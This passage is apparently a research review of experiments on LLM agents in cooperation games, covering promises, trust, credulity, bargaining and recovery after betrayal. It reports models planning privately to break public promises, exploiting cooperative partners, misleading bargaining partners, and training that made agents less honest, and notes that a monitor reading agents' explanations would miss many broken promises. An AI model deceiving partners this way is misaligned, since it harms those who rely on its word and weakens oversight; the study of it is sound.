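Qwen and Granite, the two models that had mostly alternated between moves, changed about as much in Harmony as in the prisoner's dilemma, so belief in the messages is a poor explanation for most of their change. Belief is a more plausible explanation for Gemma and Falcon, whose cooperation rose by about 10 points in the prisoner's dilemma and hardly at all in Harmony. However, they already cooperated so often in Harmony that messages could not have raised their cooperation much.

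The labels and order of the options could also explain the result. The cooperative move was always called A and listed first in the instructions. If a message makes a model more decisive and the model leans towards the first option, cooperation will rise without any trust. Lorè and colleagues did not repeat the games with the labels swapped.

### What replaying the decisions adds

The replay experiments changed only the current message. From the model's probabilities of choosing A in two successive rounds, *p* and *q*, Lorè and colleagues calculated the chance that its moves would differ, which is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of text took off this chance, compared with no text at all. Negative values mean that the text made the model less steady:

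| Text before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

The irrelevant text was plain facts, such as that the sky is blue. In Qwen, it had more than half the effect of a real message, so a promise and a partner are unnecessary for much of that effect. But the same facts made Qwen less steady when they appeared to come from the partner, and the partner's real message lost two thirds of its effect when it appeared as Qwen's own. Qwen's choice therefore depends on both a message's content and its apparent sender. In Falcon, a real message had no more effect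 than irrelevant text.

All four models were steadier after a relevant message from their partner than after an irrelevant one, by 21 points in Qwen, 10 in Granite, 6 in Gemma and 5 in Falcon. But after a relevant message, Gemma and Granite were no steadier than after no message. Their large or moderate changes over whole games probably came from earlier rounds or from messages they had written themselves.

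These results do not measure cooperation, because a model that chooses A with a probability of 0.9 in both rounds has the same 18% chance of switching as one that chooses A with a probability of 0.1. The replays show that a partner's words can make some models more consistent, but they don't show whether the models relied on those words.

The models differed more in the replay that paired the partner's last move with a cooperative or selfish message. After the partner cooperated, Gemma was 11.9 points more likely to switch if the message was selfish than if it was cooperative. After the partner defected, Gemma was 24.3 points less likely to switch if the message was selfish. Granite showed the same pattern, with differences of 19.9 and 12.7 points. The wording changed Falcon's switching rate by 39.8 points after cooperation but barely changed it after defection. Qwen's differences were under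 4 points in both cases.

Gemma and Granite were least steady when the partner's words contradicted its last move. An agent with calibrated trust has to compare words and moves in this way, but the result doesn't show that either model drew the right conclusion. A switch could mean that the model stopped trusting a liar or that it went back to believing one. Qwen's cooperation rose most with messages, and its steadiness depended least on whether the words matched the partner's record, so it is the model to test first for credulity.

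Lorè and colleagues also compared Qwen's and Falcon's internal activity after cooperative and selfish messages, then removed the difference as each model chose a move in a new prisoner's dilemma. Removing it at the most sensitive layer raised Qwen's rate of switching from 6% to 70%. The models evidently use something in this signal when they act. It may represent the partner's intention or simply the move that the message favours, because the two always went together. The researchers did not remove a random signal for comparison, so the intervention itself may have caused some of the switching.

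### One word in the stag hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* reports the largest effect, in a four-player stag hunt, where believing a promise is sensible. If all four players hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters earn 3 and the stag hunters earn nothing. In groups made up of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, the cooperation rate rose from 0% without communication to 96.7% when each agent could first broadcast a single word. In groups with two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The word "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds.

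An agent should hunt the stag if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%. If the three decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to hunt it. Four matching broadcasts can plausibly make an agent that confident, because nobody gains by lying. A hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the others do, and an agent that expects the others to hunt the stag does best by joining them. The result shows that one word can solve a coordination problem, but it is weak evidence of how agents treat a promise that the sender would profit from breaking. The prompts also helped, because they included instructions to find a word that would convince the others, and then to consider whether the words received signalled cooperation or a trick.

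*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up with the same four models, suggests that 96.7% is somewhat high. Its 20 groups played five rounds instead of three, with the randomness of the models' answers set to its minimum. All four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds, and individual agents chose it 89% of the time. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% in the first round to 85% in the fifth, even though the experimenters had planted no liar. A group with a planted liar can never succeed in this game, because a single hare hunter ruins the hunt.

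### Promises in public-goods games

In a public-goods game the sender does profit from breaking its promise. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, built what they call the Hierarchical Game, a public-goods game to which they could add messages, a manager and elections. Its basic version is the five-player game worked through earlier. In one experiment, five copies of the same model played 20 rounds without a manager. They could send public messages, private messages, both or neither. The mean contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

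| | No messages | Public | Private | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Average | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |

Seyedin and colleagues report these results mainly as a cooperation rate, which rose from 59% without messages to 92% with public ones and 70% with private ones. The rate counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, whether an agent gives one token or 20. Claude's rate was therefore 100% in every condition, even though public messages doubled its contribution. Average contributions in tokens followed a similar pattern to the rates, but groups with public messages still kept more than a quarter of what they could have contributed.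 Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so public messages raised the average payoff from about 23.6 tokens a round to 28.7.

Private messages may have had less effect because agents read fewer of them. Each agent could send a private message to only one recipient, so a group read at most five per round. Five public messages would be read twenty times, since each had four readers. Seyedin and colleagues suggest instead that public messages create norms, while private ones invite side deals. A fair comparison would let every agent send the same private message to all four others.

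The figures are also unstable. Seyedin and colleagues ran the same models without messages or a manager in two separate experiments. Gemini cooperated in 96% of cases in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek cooperated in 64% and 97%. Each condition had only a few trials, and they don't report how much the results varied. Gemini's drop from 55.5% without messages to 31.5% with private ones is smaller than the gap between its two baselines, so it isn't good evidence that private messages do harm. The increase in Grok's contributions from almost nothing to 19 tokens is much harder to attribute to chance.

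Qwen was the model that broke its promises. A classifier flagged a promise as broken when the contribution differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%. When a message gave no number, the classifier estimated one, for example by treating a vague promise of a high contribution as 17.5 tokens. It flagged 33.5% of Qwen's promises when messages were public and 20.3% when agents could use both channels. Over all the experiments, including those with a manager, the figure was 13.3%. Even so, copies of Qwen that had contributed nothing when they could not communicate gave about 5 tokens each when they could.

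It is not entirely clear whether agents saw each other's promises before choosing their contributions. The published prompt asks for a public message and a contribution in the same reply. If the games without a manager also worked this way, an agent read the others' promises only after choosing its own contribution for that round. The promises could then influence the next round, as evidence of what the group expects, but agents could not use them to predict the promised contributions before choosing their own.

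Claude's result also contrasts with that of Shi and colleagues, whose copies of Claude Opus 4.6 promised to contribute and gave nothing. The two games have almost the same incentives, but the studies used different models and prompts, and Shi and colleagues asked for a private plan before the announcement. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Seyedin and colleagues ran their games in June 2026, mostly with models released in 2024 and 2025, which is another reason not to assume their results apply to newer models.

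#### Mixed groups

Deployed agents will often interact with models unlike themselves. Seyedin and colleagues formed groups from five of the six models, leaving out a different one each time, and let them talk without a manager. The group without Qwen cooperated in 99.5% of cases, compared with 80.5% to 90% for the groups with Qwen. In the four groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions drifted towards zero by round 20. However, when a single Qwen was grouped with four copies of Claude, it kept contributing almost everything, and the group cooperated in 99.5% of cases.

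Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can restrain one defector but not two, though one of their groups fits this poorly. When they left out Grok, Qwen was the only defector, yet cooperation was just 85.5%. If the other four models always contributed something, Qwen must have contributed in only about 28% of rounds, compared with 98% when it was grouped with four Claudes. Both groups had one defector, so the number of defectors cannot explain the gap. Four Claudes may set a clearer example than four different models, or chance may have played a part, since each group had only two trials.

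#### When promises raise contributions and lower payoffs

Higher contributions do not always leave a group better off. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* also describes a ten-round public-goods game in which players could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 tokens to 128. The paper's explanation is that agents who announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation alone cannot have caused the fall, because it only moves tokens between players. If the rates are shares of the endowment, players would have averaged about 258 tokens before punishment without messages and 285 with them. Punishment must then have consumed roughly 73 tokens per player without messages and 158 with them. Agents may punish more harshly when a low contribution also breaks a promise,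 though the averages cannot confirm this.

The same paper tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview with a multiplier of 4, and their cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 100% with them. In a group of four, that multiplier gives a player back exactly one token for each token they contribute, so they gain nothing by breaking a promise to contribute. The result is therefore a success of coordination, like the one in the stag hunt.

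### Whether reasoning models are harder to move

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might see through promises more easily, but they might also free-ride more regardless of what anyone says. *Corrupted by Reasoning* provides the best-known evidence that they free-ride more. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public-goods game with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, and each agent chose every round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Conventional models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B) on average, while reasoning models contributed between 5.4 (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting).

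The comparison is limited because the two groups of models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and because o1-preview and the highest setting of o3-mini each had only one run. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, which is the opposite of what the main finding would lead one to expect.

A cleaner test is to compare the same model with and without reasoning, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) did in ten cooperation games. The reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek all scored higher on strategic depth, but the effect on cooperation depended on the developer. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than V3, while Gemini hardly changed. Reasoning seems to help models analyze a game without determining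 which outcome they pursue.

These results also don't show that reasoning makes an agent less credulous, because the agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could not communicate and so received no promises. But their low contributions leave more room for a promise to increase cooperation. By comparison, in a public-goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B answered without explicit reasoning and cooperated in at least 99.5% of cases, leaving little room for an increase. This was true both with no history in its prompt and with the longest history tested.

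### Belief, norm or wording

Three explanations fit most of these results. An agent may believe the promise and expect its partner to cooperate. It may follow a norm, such as doing its share once the group has agreed on a plan, whatever it expects from the others. Or cooperative wording may make a cooperative answer more likely, since a language model's output depends on the text before it. The difference matters for security because a record of broken promises should protect an agent that weighs evidence about its partner, but may do little for one that responds to cooperative wording.

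The strongest evidence that agents use promises as information comes from an experiment by El Mir and colleagues that varied who could see them. Four agents played a stag hunt in a ring, where each saw messages from only two of the other three. Groups cooperated fully in 5% of rounds when the prompt disclosed this limit and in 100% when it did not. Agents apparently cared about a missing promise when they knew it was missing. However, the undisclosed version also left out the number of players, so agents could not tell that anyone was missing. The wording also had an effect even when everyone saw every message, with groups cooperating in 70% of rounds under the disclosed wording and 100% under the other.

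Some agents cooperate when no expectation about their partners could justify it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents' contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the pool returned nothing. Agents that contribute to such a pool may be following a norm of giving, or may not have worked out the payoffs.

Wording clearly matters even when the incentives stay the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, cooperation in a public-goods game began at roughly 40% to 60% and fell over ten rounds, often more steeply when the prompts were in Vietnamese instead of English. The paper suggests that English prompts may call up more material about fairness, in which case the prompt language would be influencing the agents' norms.

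Seyedin and colleagues tried to change agents' beliefs directly by telling them that the other players were human, artificial, a mixture or unknown. This did not change the behaviour of five of the six models. The result is limited evidence that beliefs don't affect behaviour, because an elected manager could punish free-riders in these games and cooperation was already between 96% and 100%. Knowing that a partner is human also gives an agent little information about whether the partner will keep its word.

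Agents' moves and written reasoning are both limited evidence of why they act as they do. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) compares the moves of agents in a stag hunt with a rule that estimates how likely the others are to cooperate and acts when the estimate passes a cutoff, but warns that a match would not show that the agents keep such an estimate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed 8,807 private thoughts from 45 runs and found that some models explicitly planned to withhold help, though it acknowledges that such text may justify a decision instead of producing it.

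Controls can separate the explanations more reliably. The trust game suits this best if only the receiver speaks, because a sender that makes no promise cannot be acting to keep its own word. The table shows how each type of sender should change its transfer, compared with receiving no message:

| Receiver's message | Believes promises | Follows a norm of cooperating once the partner proposes it | Responds to friendly wording |
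|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly promise to return half | Sends more | Sends more | Sends more |
| The figure "50%" and nothing else | Sends more | Sends more | Little change |
| Friendly words without a promise | Little change | Little change | Sends more |
| Friendly promise to return a tenth | Sends less | Little change | Sends more |
| Friendly promise to return half, when a computer will set the return at random | Little change | Sends more | Sends more |

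The usual test, the ordinary promise in the first row, cannot distinguish the three senders. Making the return random separates belief from the norm, because the promise no longer predicts the return. Some norm-followers might decide that a proposal the partner cannot carry out doesn't count, so the prompt should state that the partner wrote its message before learning about the computer. Real agents may also combine the three motives, in which case the size of each difference in points sent is more informative than a single label.

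## What a promise-breaker gains from agents that believe it

Believing promises is risky only if some partners break them, and models differ greatly in how often they do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, by Shi and colleagues, reports an average rate of 56.6%, but this also counts cases where a model announced a selfish action and then did something else. A partner deciding whether to rely on a promise needs to know how often models break promises to cooperate.

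The promise-breaker's gain is clear in two of the six games. The first is a public-goods game in which each player has 5 tokens and the multiplier is 1.5. The second is the diner's dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 points to the person who eats it and costs 8, while the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. In a group of five, a diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gets 5 more points of value and pays 1.2 more, for a net gain of 3.8. Each of the others also pays 1.2 more. Each diner earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

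The table shows roughly what percentage of promises to cooperate each model broke, calculated from the results for groups of three, four and five:

| | Promises to order the cheap dish | Promises to contribute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-5-nano | 100 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50 | 33 |
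| Qwen3-30B | 42 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 44 |

GPT-5's promises to cooperate were therefore worthless in both games, while Qwen3-30B kept every promise to contribute. The diner's dilemma figures rest on only 12 promises per model, each decided by the most common of five answers. A model may also be less likely to keep a promise that the experimenters assigned to it than one it chose itself.

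Across all six games, the models took 72.9% of the opportunities to profit without harming the group, but only 38.4% of those to profit at its expense. The second figure is lower than the table suggests partly because agents in some games could gain more without harming the group. In the weakest-link game, for example, an agent that had promised too much effort could usually gain most by reducing its effort to the lowest level any other agent had announced, which left the group's reward unchanged.

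Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, most of these explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues had prompted the models for only brief reasoning, so an omission is weak evidence about what a model considered. Still, a monitor that searches an agent's explanations for mentions of lying would miss many broken promises.

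### Private plans and public announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let agents choose their own announcements and play for ten rounds. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five, using the same six games. In each round, every agent planned privately, made a public announcement and then chose its actual move. The agents announced in a fixed order, each seeing the announcements before its own, and all of them saw every announcement before moving. After the round, every agent saw all the moves and payoffs and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). Its ratings and comments were added to its next planning prompt.

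All five agents used the same model in 18 of the 126 conditions. In the other 108, one or two agents used a different model from the rest. Each condition had 20 runs.

When agents broke an announcement, they had usually planned to. In public-goods groups made up of copies of a single model, the private plan differed from the announcement in 92% to 95% of these cases. However, in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss or everyone takes a larger one, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were planned. The planning prompt had agents give the move and the announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Like other written reasoning, a private plan also may not show what caused the move.

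The rate at which an agent breaks its announcements does not show whether it is exploiting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, five copies of GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of their announcements and five copies of Llama broke 98.4%. The GPT-5.2 agents promised to order the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, and each earned exactly 2.00 points. The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and they earned an average of 2.99 points.

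### Who loses to whom in mixed groups

Mixing models produced large differences in payoff. The table covers groups in which one agent ran on a different model from the other four. The last two columns give the percentage of orders that were for the cheap dish. These percentages can be derived from the payoffs because all five diners split the bill equally, so two diners' payoffs differ by exactly 5 points whenever only one of them orders the expensive dish.

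| Lone agent and group | Lone agent announces | Lone agent earns | Each of the others earns | Lone agent orders cheap | Others order cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama among four GPTs | First | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31 | 0 |
| Llama among four GPTs | Last | 0.23 | 2.68 | 58 | 9 |
| Llama among four Claudes | First | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52 | 0 |
| Llama among four Claudes | Last | −0.10 | 2.67 | 56 | 0 |
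| GPT among four Llamas | First | 4.15 | 2.60 | 66 | 97 |
| GPT among four Llamas | Last | 6.31 | 1.82 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude among four Llamas | First | 5.99 | 1.95 | 11 | 92 |
| Claude among four Llamas | Last | 5.54 | 1.98 | 12 | 83 |

Llama earned less than its partners in every case. The largest average gap was 4.49 points per round, close to the maximum of 5, when a GPT announced last among four Llamas.

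A gap of this kind combines one side's loss with the other's gain. A lone Llama that had always ordered expensive among the GPTs would have earned about 2 points a round, so it lost 1.2 to 1.8 points by ordering cheap. Each GPT gained only 0.4 to 0.7, because the four shared the benefit. A lone GPT that announced last among four Llamas earned 6.31 points a round, compared with 3 if all five had ordered cheap. A single selfish agent therefore has more to gain by joining a cooperative group than a selfish group has by admitting one cooperator.

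When GPT and Claude played together, neither side gained or lost. Almost every agent chose the expensive option and earned 2 points, whatever the others had said. In groups of four GPTs and one Claude, the GPTs broke 66% to 76% of their promises, but no agent acted on the false ones.

In one exception to the pattern of Llama losing, two Llamas playing with three GPTs earned 4.38 points each, while the GPTs earned 1.53. These payoffs imply that the GPTs ordered cheap about 90% of the time, and Shi and colleagues do not explain why. Two Llamas playing with three Claudes lost about as badly as a single Llama did. Which model exploits which can therefore depend on the mix, so developers should test the combination of agents they intend to deploy.

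#### The order of announcements

Llama's average payoff among GPTs fell from 0.82 when it announced first to 0.23 when it announced last, even though an agent that announces last has heard everyone else's announcements. Shi and colleagues conclude that extra information does not help an agent that trusts it too much.

Every agent saw all the announcements before placing its order, so announcing last gave Llama no extra information for that decision. The sequence of announcements could only affect what each agent announced and how the others responded. It made little difference to Llama when the other agents were Claudes. When the other agents were Llamas, announcing last greatly helped a lone GPT but slightly lowered a lone Claude's payoff. These results don't support a general rule about who should speak first.

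### Whether Llama lost by believing promises

Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. On this account, Llama orders the cheap option when GPT and Claude promise to do the same, but they order the expensive one regardless. That would make Llama a credulous conditional cooperator.

The groups of GPTs partly fit this explanation. The GPTs broke 79% of their announcements when Llama announced first and 88% when it announced last, mostly by promising to order cheap and then ordering expensive. If Llama believed them, it could easily have lost money.

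The groups of Claudes fit this pattern poorly. Claude broke only 14% of its announcements when Llama announced first and 26% when Llama announced last. Because the Claudes almost always ordered expensive, they must have announced this in advance 86% and 74% of the time, respectively. Llama still ordered cheap in more than half of the rounds, and it earned less than it did among the GPTs. Most of the shortfall probably came from cooperating with agents that had said they would not.

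When a lone GPT announced last among four Llamas, it always ordered expensive and broke 51% of its announcements, so it honestly announced its selfish order about half the time. The Llamas ordered expensive only 10% of the time overall. Even if all of those orders followed an honest announcement from GPT, the Llamas still ordered cheap about four times out of five after GPT said it would order expensive. They could hardly have been relying on each other's promises either, since they mostly announced expensive orders themselves.

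The one-shot study found something similar in an older model. Llama 3.3 70B's choices in the diner's dilemma barely depended on anyone's announcement. It ordered the cheap dish in 21 of 24 scenarios, although the number of other diners promising to do so ranged from none to all. In half of the scenarios, Shi and colleagues told the model that it had announced the expensive dish, and it ordered the cheap one in all of those.

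A general tendency to cooperate therefore explains more of Llama's losses than credulity does. Llama-4-Maverick ordered cheap almost every time among its own copies but only 31% to 58% of the time when it was alone among GPTs or Claudes, so it seems to respond to how its partners behave, though too little to protect itself. Mixed games without announcements would show how much the promises added.

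### Why ten rounds did not close the gap

After each round, Llama saw who had broken an announcement and what everyone had earned. When it was the only Llama in a group of GPTs, its average trust rating of them was about 1.2 in the first five rounds and between 1.2 and 1.8 in the last five. It considered them liars or probable liars but kept ordering cheap, so it lost as much as an agent that still believed them would have.

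When Llama played among Claudes, its average trust in them rose from about 2 in the first half of the game to above 3 in the second. The scale measures whether an agent does what it says, so a Claude that announced the expensive dish and ordered it deserved a high rating. A partner that promised to cooperate and did could get the same rating. Neither rating helps an agent choose in this game, because ordering the expensive dish earns 3.8 points more whatever the others do. A more useful record would track a partner's reliability separately from how much its moves lower the agent's score.

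Shi and colleagues state that the gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. But the payoffs they give for mixed groups are averages over the ten rounds, so they cannot show whether Llama was learning. Its 31% rate of cheap orders among GPTs could mean that it cooperated now and then throughout, which would be a lasting weakness, or that it cooperated for three rounds and then stopped, which would be a fairly modest loss in exchange for finding out what its partners were like.

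### Payoff gaps that are not exploitation

The gaps were much smaller in the public-goods game. A lone Llama earned between 0.08 and 0.36 points less per round than its GPT or Claude partners. All players receive the same share of the pool, so the gap is only the extra tokens Llama contributed.

The widest gap in points in the study came from a game about a crowded bar. An agent that goes to the bar earns 10 points if fewer than half of the group go and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays at home earns nothing. A lone Claude that announced last among four Llamas earned 8.55 points a round, 8.51 more than the average Llama, although the paper's main text puts the gaps in this game below 0.40. Claude took an opportunity that the Llamas had left unused, apparently without harming them. In groups of their own they did no better, nearly always staying at home and earning about zero.

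A tester can tell exploitation from a harmless gap with the exploitation-loss formula, but not by comparing the agent's payoff with its partners'.

### Becoming honest without becoming cooperative

Promise-breaking does not always persist. In public-goods groups made up of five copies of one model, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 began by breaking almost every announcement and soon became mostly honest, whereas Llama did not. The table gives the percentage of broken announcements and the average contribution in tokens, which follows from the payoffs:

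| | Broken, round 1 | Broken, round 2 | Broken, round 5 | Broken, round 10 | Contribution, round 1 | Contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 62 | 11 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 17 | 6 | 8 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 89 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

By the end, the GPT agents were mostly honest about contributing almost nothing. None was exploiting the others, but each earned about 5 points, the same as if the public pool had not existed. The Claude agents became honest and also began to contribute, which raised their payoff from 5.00 to 6.07 out of a possible 7.50. Their average trust in one another rose from 1.00 to 4.19. Contributions may have grown because the announcements became believable, but trust, honesty and contributions rose together, so the results do not show which came first.

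An agent that is honest about a selfish plan still gives its partner something of value, because the partner can stop contributing before it loses anything. But that honesty gives the partner no reason to cooperate. A test that rewards agents only for keeping their word would score the last-round GPTs slightly above the Claudes, even though the Claudes were better partners.

### Bargainers that gained despite being misled

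The strongest evidence that credulity need not cost money comes from an experiment on bargaining. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had pairs of agents bargain over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. Each buyer had a highest price it could accept and each seller a lowest one. The difference between these limits is the surplus, which the final price divides between the two sides. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both earned nothing.

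In some games, one agent knew both agents' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range that contained its partner's. The informed agent often tried to mislead its partner. In one game, a seller that could accept $1.29 for the rice called $1.95 a fair price. Game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus under these conditions.

The opposite happened with all five models, each of which played against a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 also acted as a judge and rated how credulous the uninformed agents were, from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting, even against their own interest). The table gives the uninformed side's average share of the surplus in per cent, along with its credulity score:

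| | Uninformed buyer's share | Buyer's credulity | Uninformed seller's share | Seller's credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 2.58 | 68 | 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 2.28 | 64 | 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66 | 2.25 | 62 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 2.31 | 67 | 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58 | 2.48 | 64 | 2.69 |

The informed agents scored only 1.01 to 1.26 out of 4 for honesty, where 1 means an agent's claims were technically true but misleading and 2 means it withheld information without lying. Misleading claims and mild credulity were therefore associated with better deals for the listeners.

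Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of an opening number to pull the final price towards it. Suppose the seller will accept no less than $1.30 and the buyer will pay no more than $2.70. A seller that knows both limits has little reason to ask for more than $2.70, so it might open at $2.60. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's limit might open at $1.20. If both then concede at the same rate, they meet at $1.90, and the buyer gets 57% of the $1.40 surplus. An opening bid makes no factual claim, so the seller cannot dismiss it as a lie.

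This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. A direct test would fix the opening prices and vary only what each side knows. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also contradict themselves about who conceded. They write in one passage that the informed side moves towards the other's opening price, which fits the payoffs, and in another that the uninformed side makes the damaging concessions.

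Despite this result, credulity may have reduced the uninformed agent's share, with the advantage of its opening price outweighing what it lost by believing false claims. To measure that loss, the experimenters would have to pair the same uninformed agent with an honest partner and, separately, with a misleading one that made identical offers.

#### The judge's scores

The credulity scores are less certain than the prices. GPT-5.2 judged games that included its own, and a model may be lenient towards reasoning like its own. It was also given both agents' true limits, so it may have rated a listener as credulous for accepting a false claim that sounded reasonable at the time.

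The scores are also close together, ranging from 2.25 to 2.69. On this scale, 2 means that an agent evaluates claims critically and 3 means that it tends to trust them without pushing back, so these scores indicate mild credulity at most. Comparing how an agent changes its offers after true and false claims would measure credulity more directly.

### What training for profit did

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested whether training an agent to earn more also teaches it to distrust misleading partners. They trained Qwen3-8B with two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if it reached no deal.

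Training only the buyer, with the seller kept fixed, lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus in the training condition, where the buyer knew both limits. Training only the seller raised the price by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. After CISPO training, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading.

Trained buyers also became less honest by 0.35 points on the judge's scale, and trained sellers by up to 0.72. Trained buyers did not become more sceptical, and when neither side knew the other's limit, the buyers' credulity rose by 0.11 points. About ten separate training runs produced a similar rise.

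In another experiment, one copy of the model learned both roles by bargaining with itself. Sellers became less honest, buyers became slightly more credulous, and they reached fewer deals. Total earnings fell by up to 14% of the surplus in games where only one side knew both limits. Better deception doesn't seem to explain the harder bargaining. In one example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the trained and untrained agents sent almost identical pleasantries, but the trained agent's offers went past its partner's limit. A defence that checks only for suspicious messages would miss this behaviour.

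### When belief costs money

When belief does change an agent's move, the cost to the agent and the promise-breaker's gain depend on the game. The table compares the payoffs when an agent believes a false promise with those when it ignores the promise and makes the safer or more selfish move:

| Situation | Loss to each believer | Gain to each promise-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, sender passes all 10 points | 10 | 30 |
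| One round of the prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 4 |
| Diner's dilemma, one believer and four promise-breakers | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Public goods with 5 tokens, one believer and four promise-breakers | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Four-player stag hunt, three believers and one promise-breaker | 3 | 0 |

The trust game is the most dangerous of these for a credulous agent, because the agent hands over its money before its partner has to do anything. In the stag hunt, a promise-breaker ruins the hunt for the other three without gaining anything. An agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to attack such a group, but one working for a competitor might have a reason. Paying agents to keep their promises would not deter an attacker that values the group's failure more than the payment.

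A seller's claim about its costs is a claim of fact, not a promise. In the bargaining experiment, the trade happened automatically once the offers crossed, so neither side could accept a deal and then break it. A false claim could only move the price, and each cent one side lost went to the other. The uninformed agents' success is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if they had to pay first and rely on a promise of delivery.

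A buyer that refuses every price above its limit can miss out on the whole surplus, but it cannot end up worse off than if it had never traded. Distrusting the seller's messages would not have protected the untrained buyers that paid more than their limit unless it also changed their bids.

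## How quickly trust is withdrawn after a betrayal and how slowly it returns

Average payoffs over a whole game, like those for Llama in the diner's dilemma, do not show whether an agent learned from its losses. To find out, the tester has to pair the agent with a partner that keeps its word, breaks it and then keeps it again, and record the agent's response in each round.

Suppose a scripted partner promises to cooperate before each of 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. It breaks its promise in rounds 11 and 12 and keeps it in all the others. Over many runs, an agent might cooperate at these invented rates, in per cent:

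| Round | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 90 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 70 |

The rate falls from 90% to 20%, so the halfway mark is 55%. Four measures describe the time course:

- Withdrawal time: the rate drops below the halfway mark in round 13, two rounds after the first broken promise.
- Depth: the rate falls by 70 percentage points.
- Recovery time: the rate is back above the halfway mark by round 20, eight rounds after the last broken promise.
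- Recovered level: the rate ends at 70%, 20 points below where it started.

Cooperation can drift over a long game even with an honest partner, so the tester should compare each round with the same round in runs where the partner keeps every promise. The tester should also count the runs in which cooperation never returns, because a final cooperation rate of 70% could mean that the agent cooperates most of the time in every run, or that cooperation recovers fully in 70% of runs and never returns in the rest.

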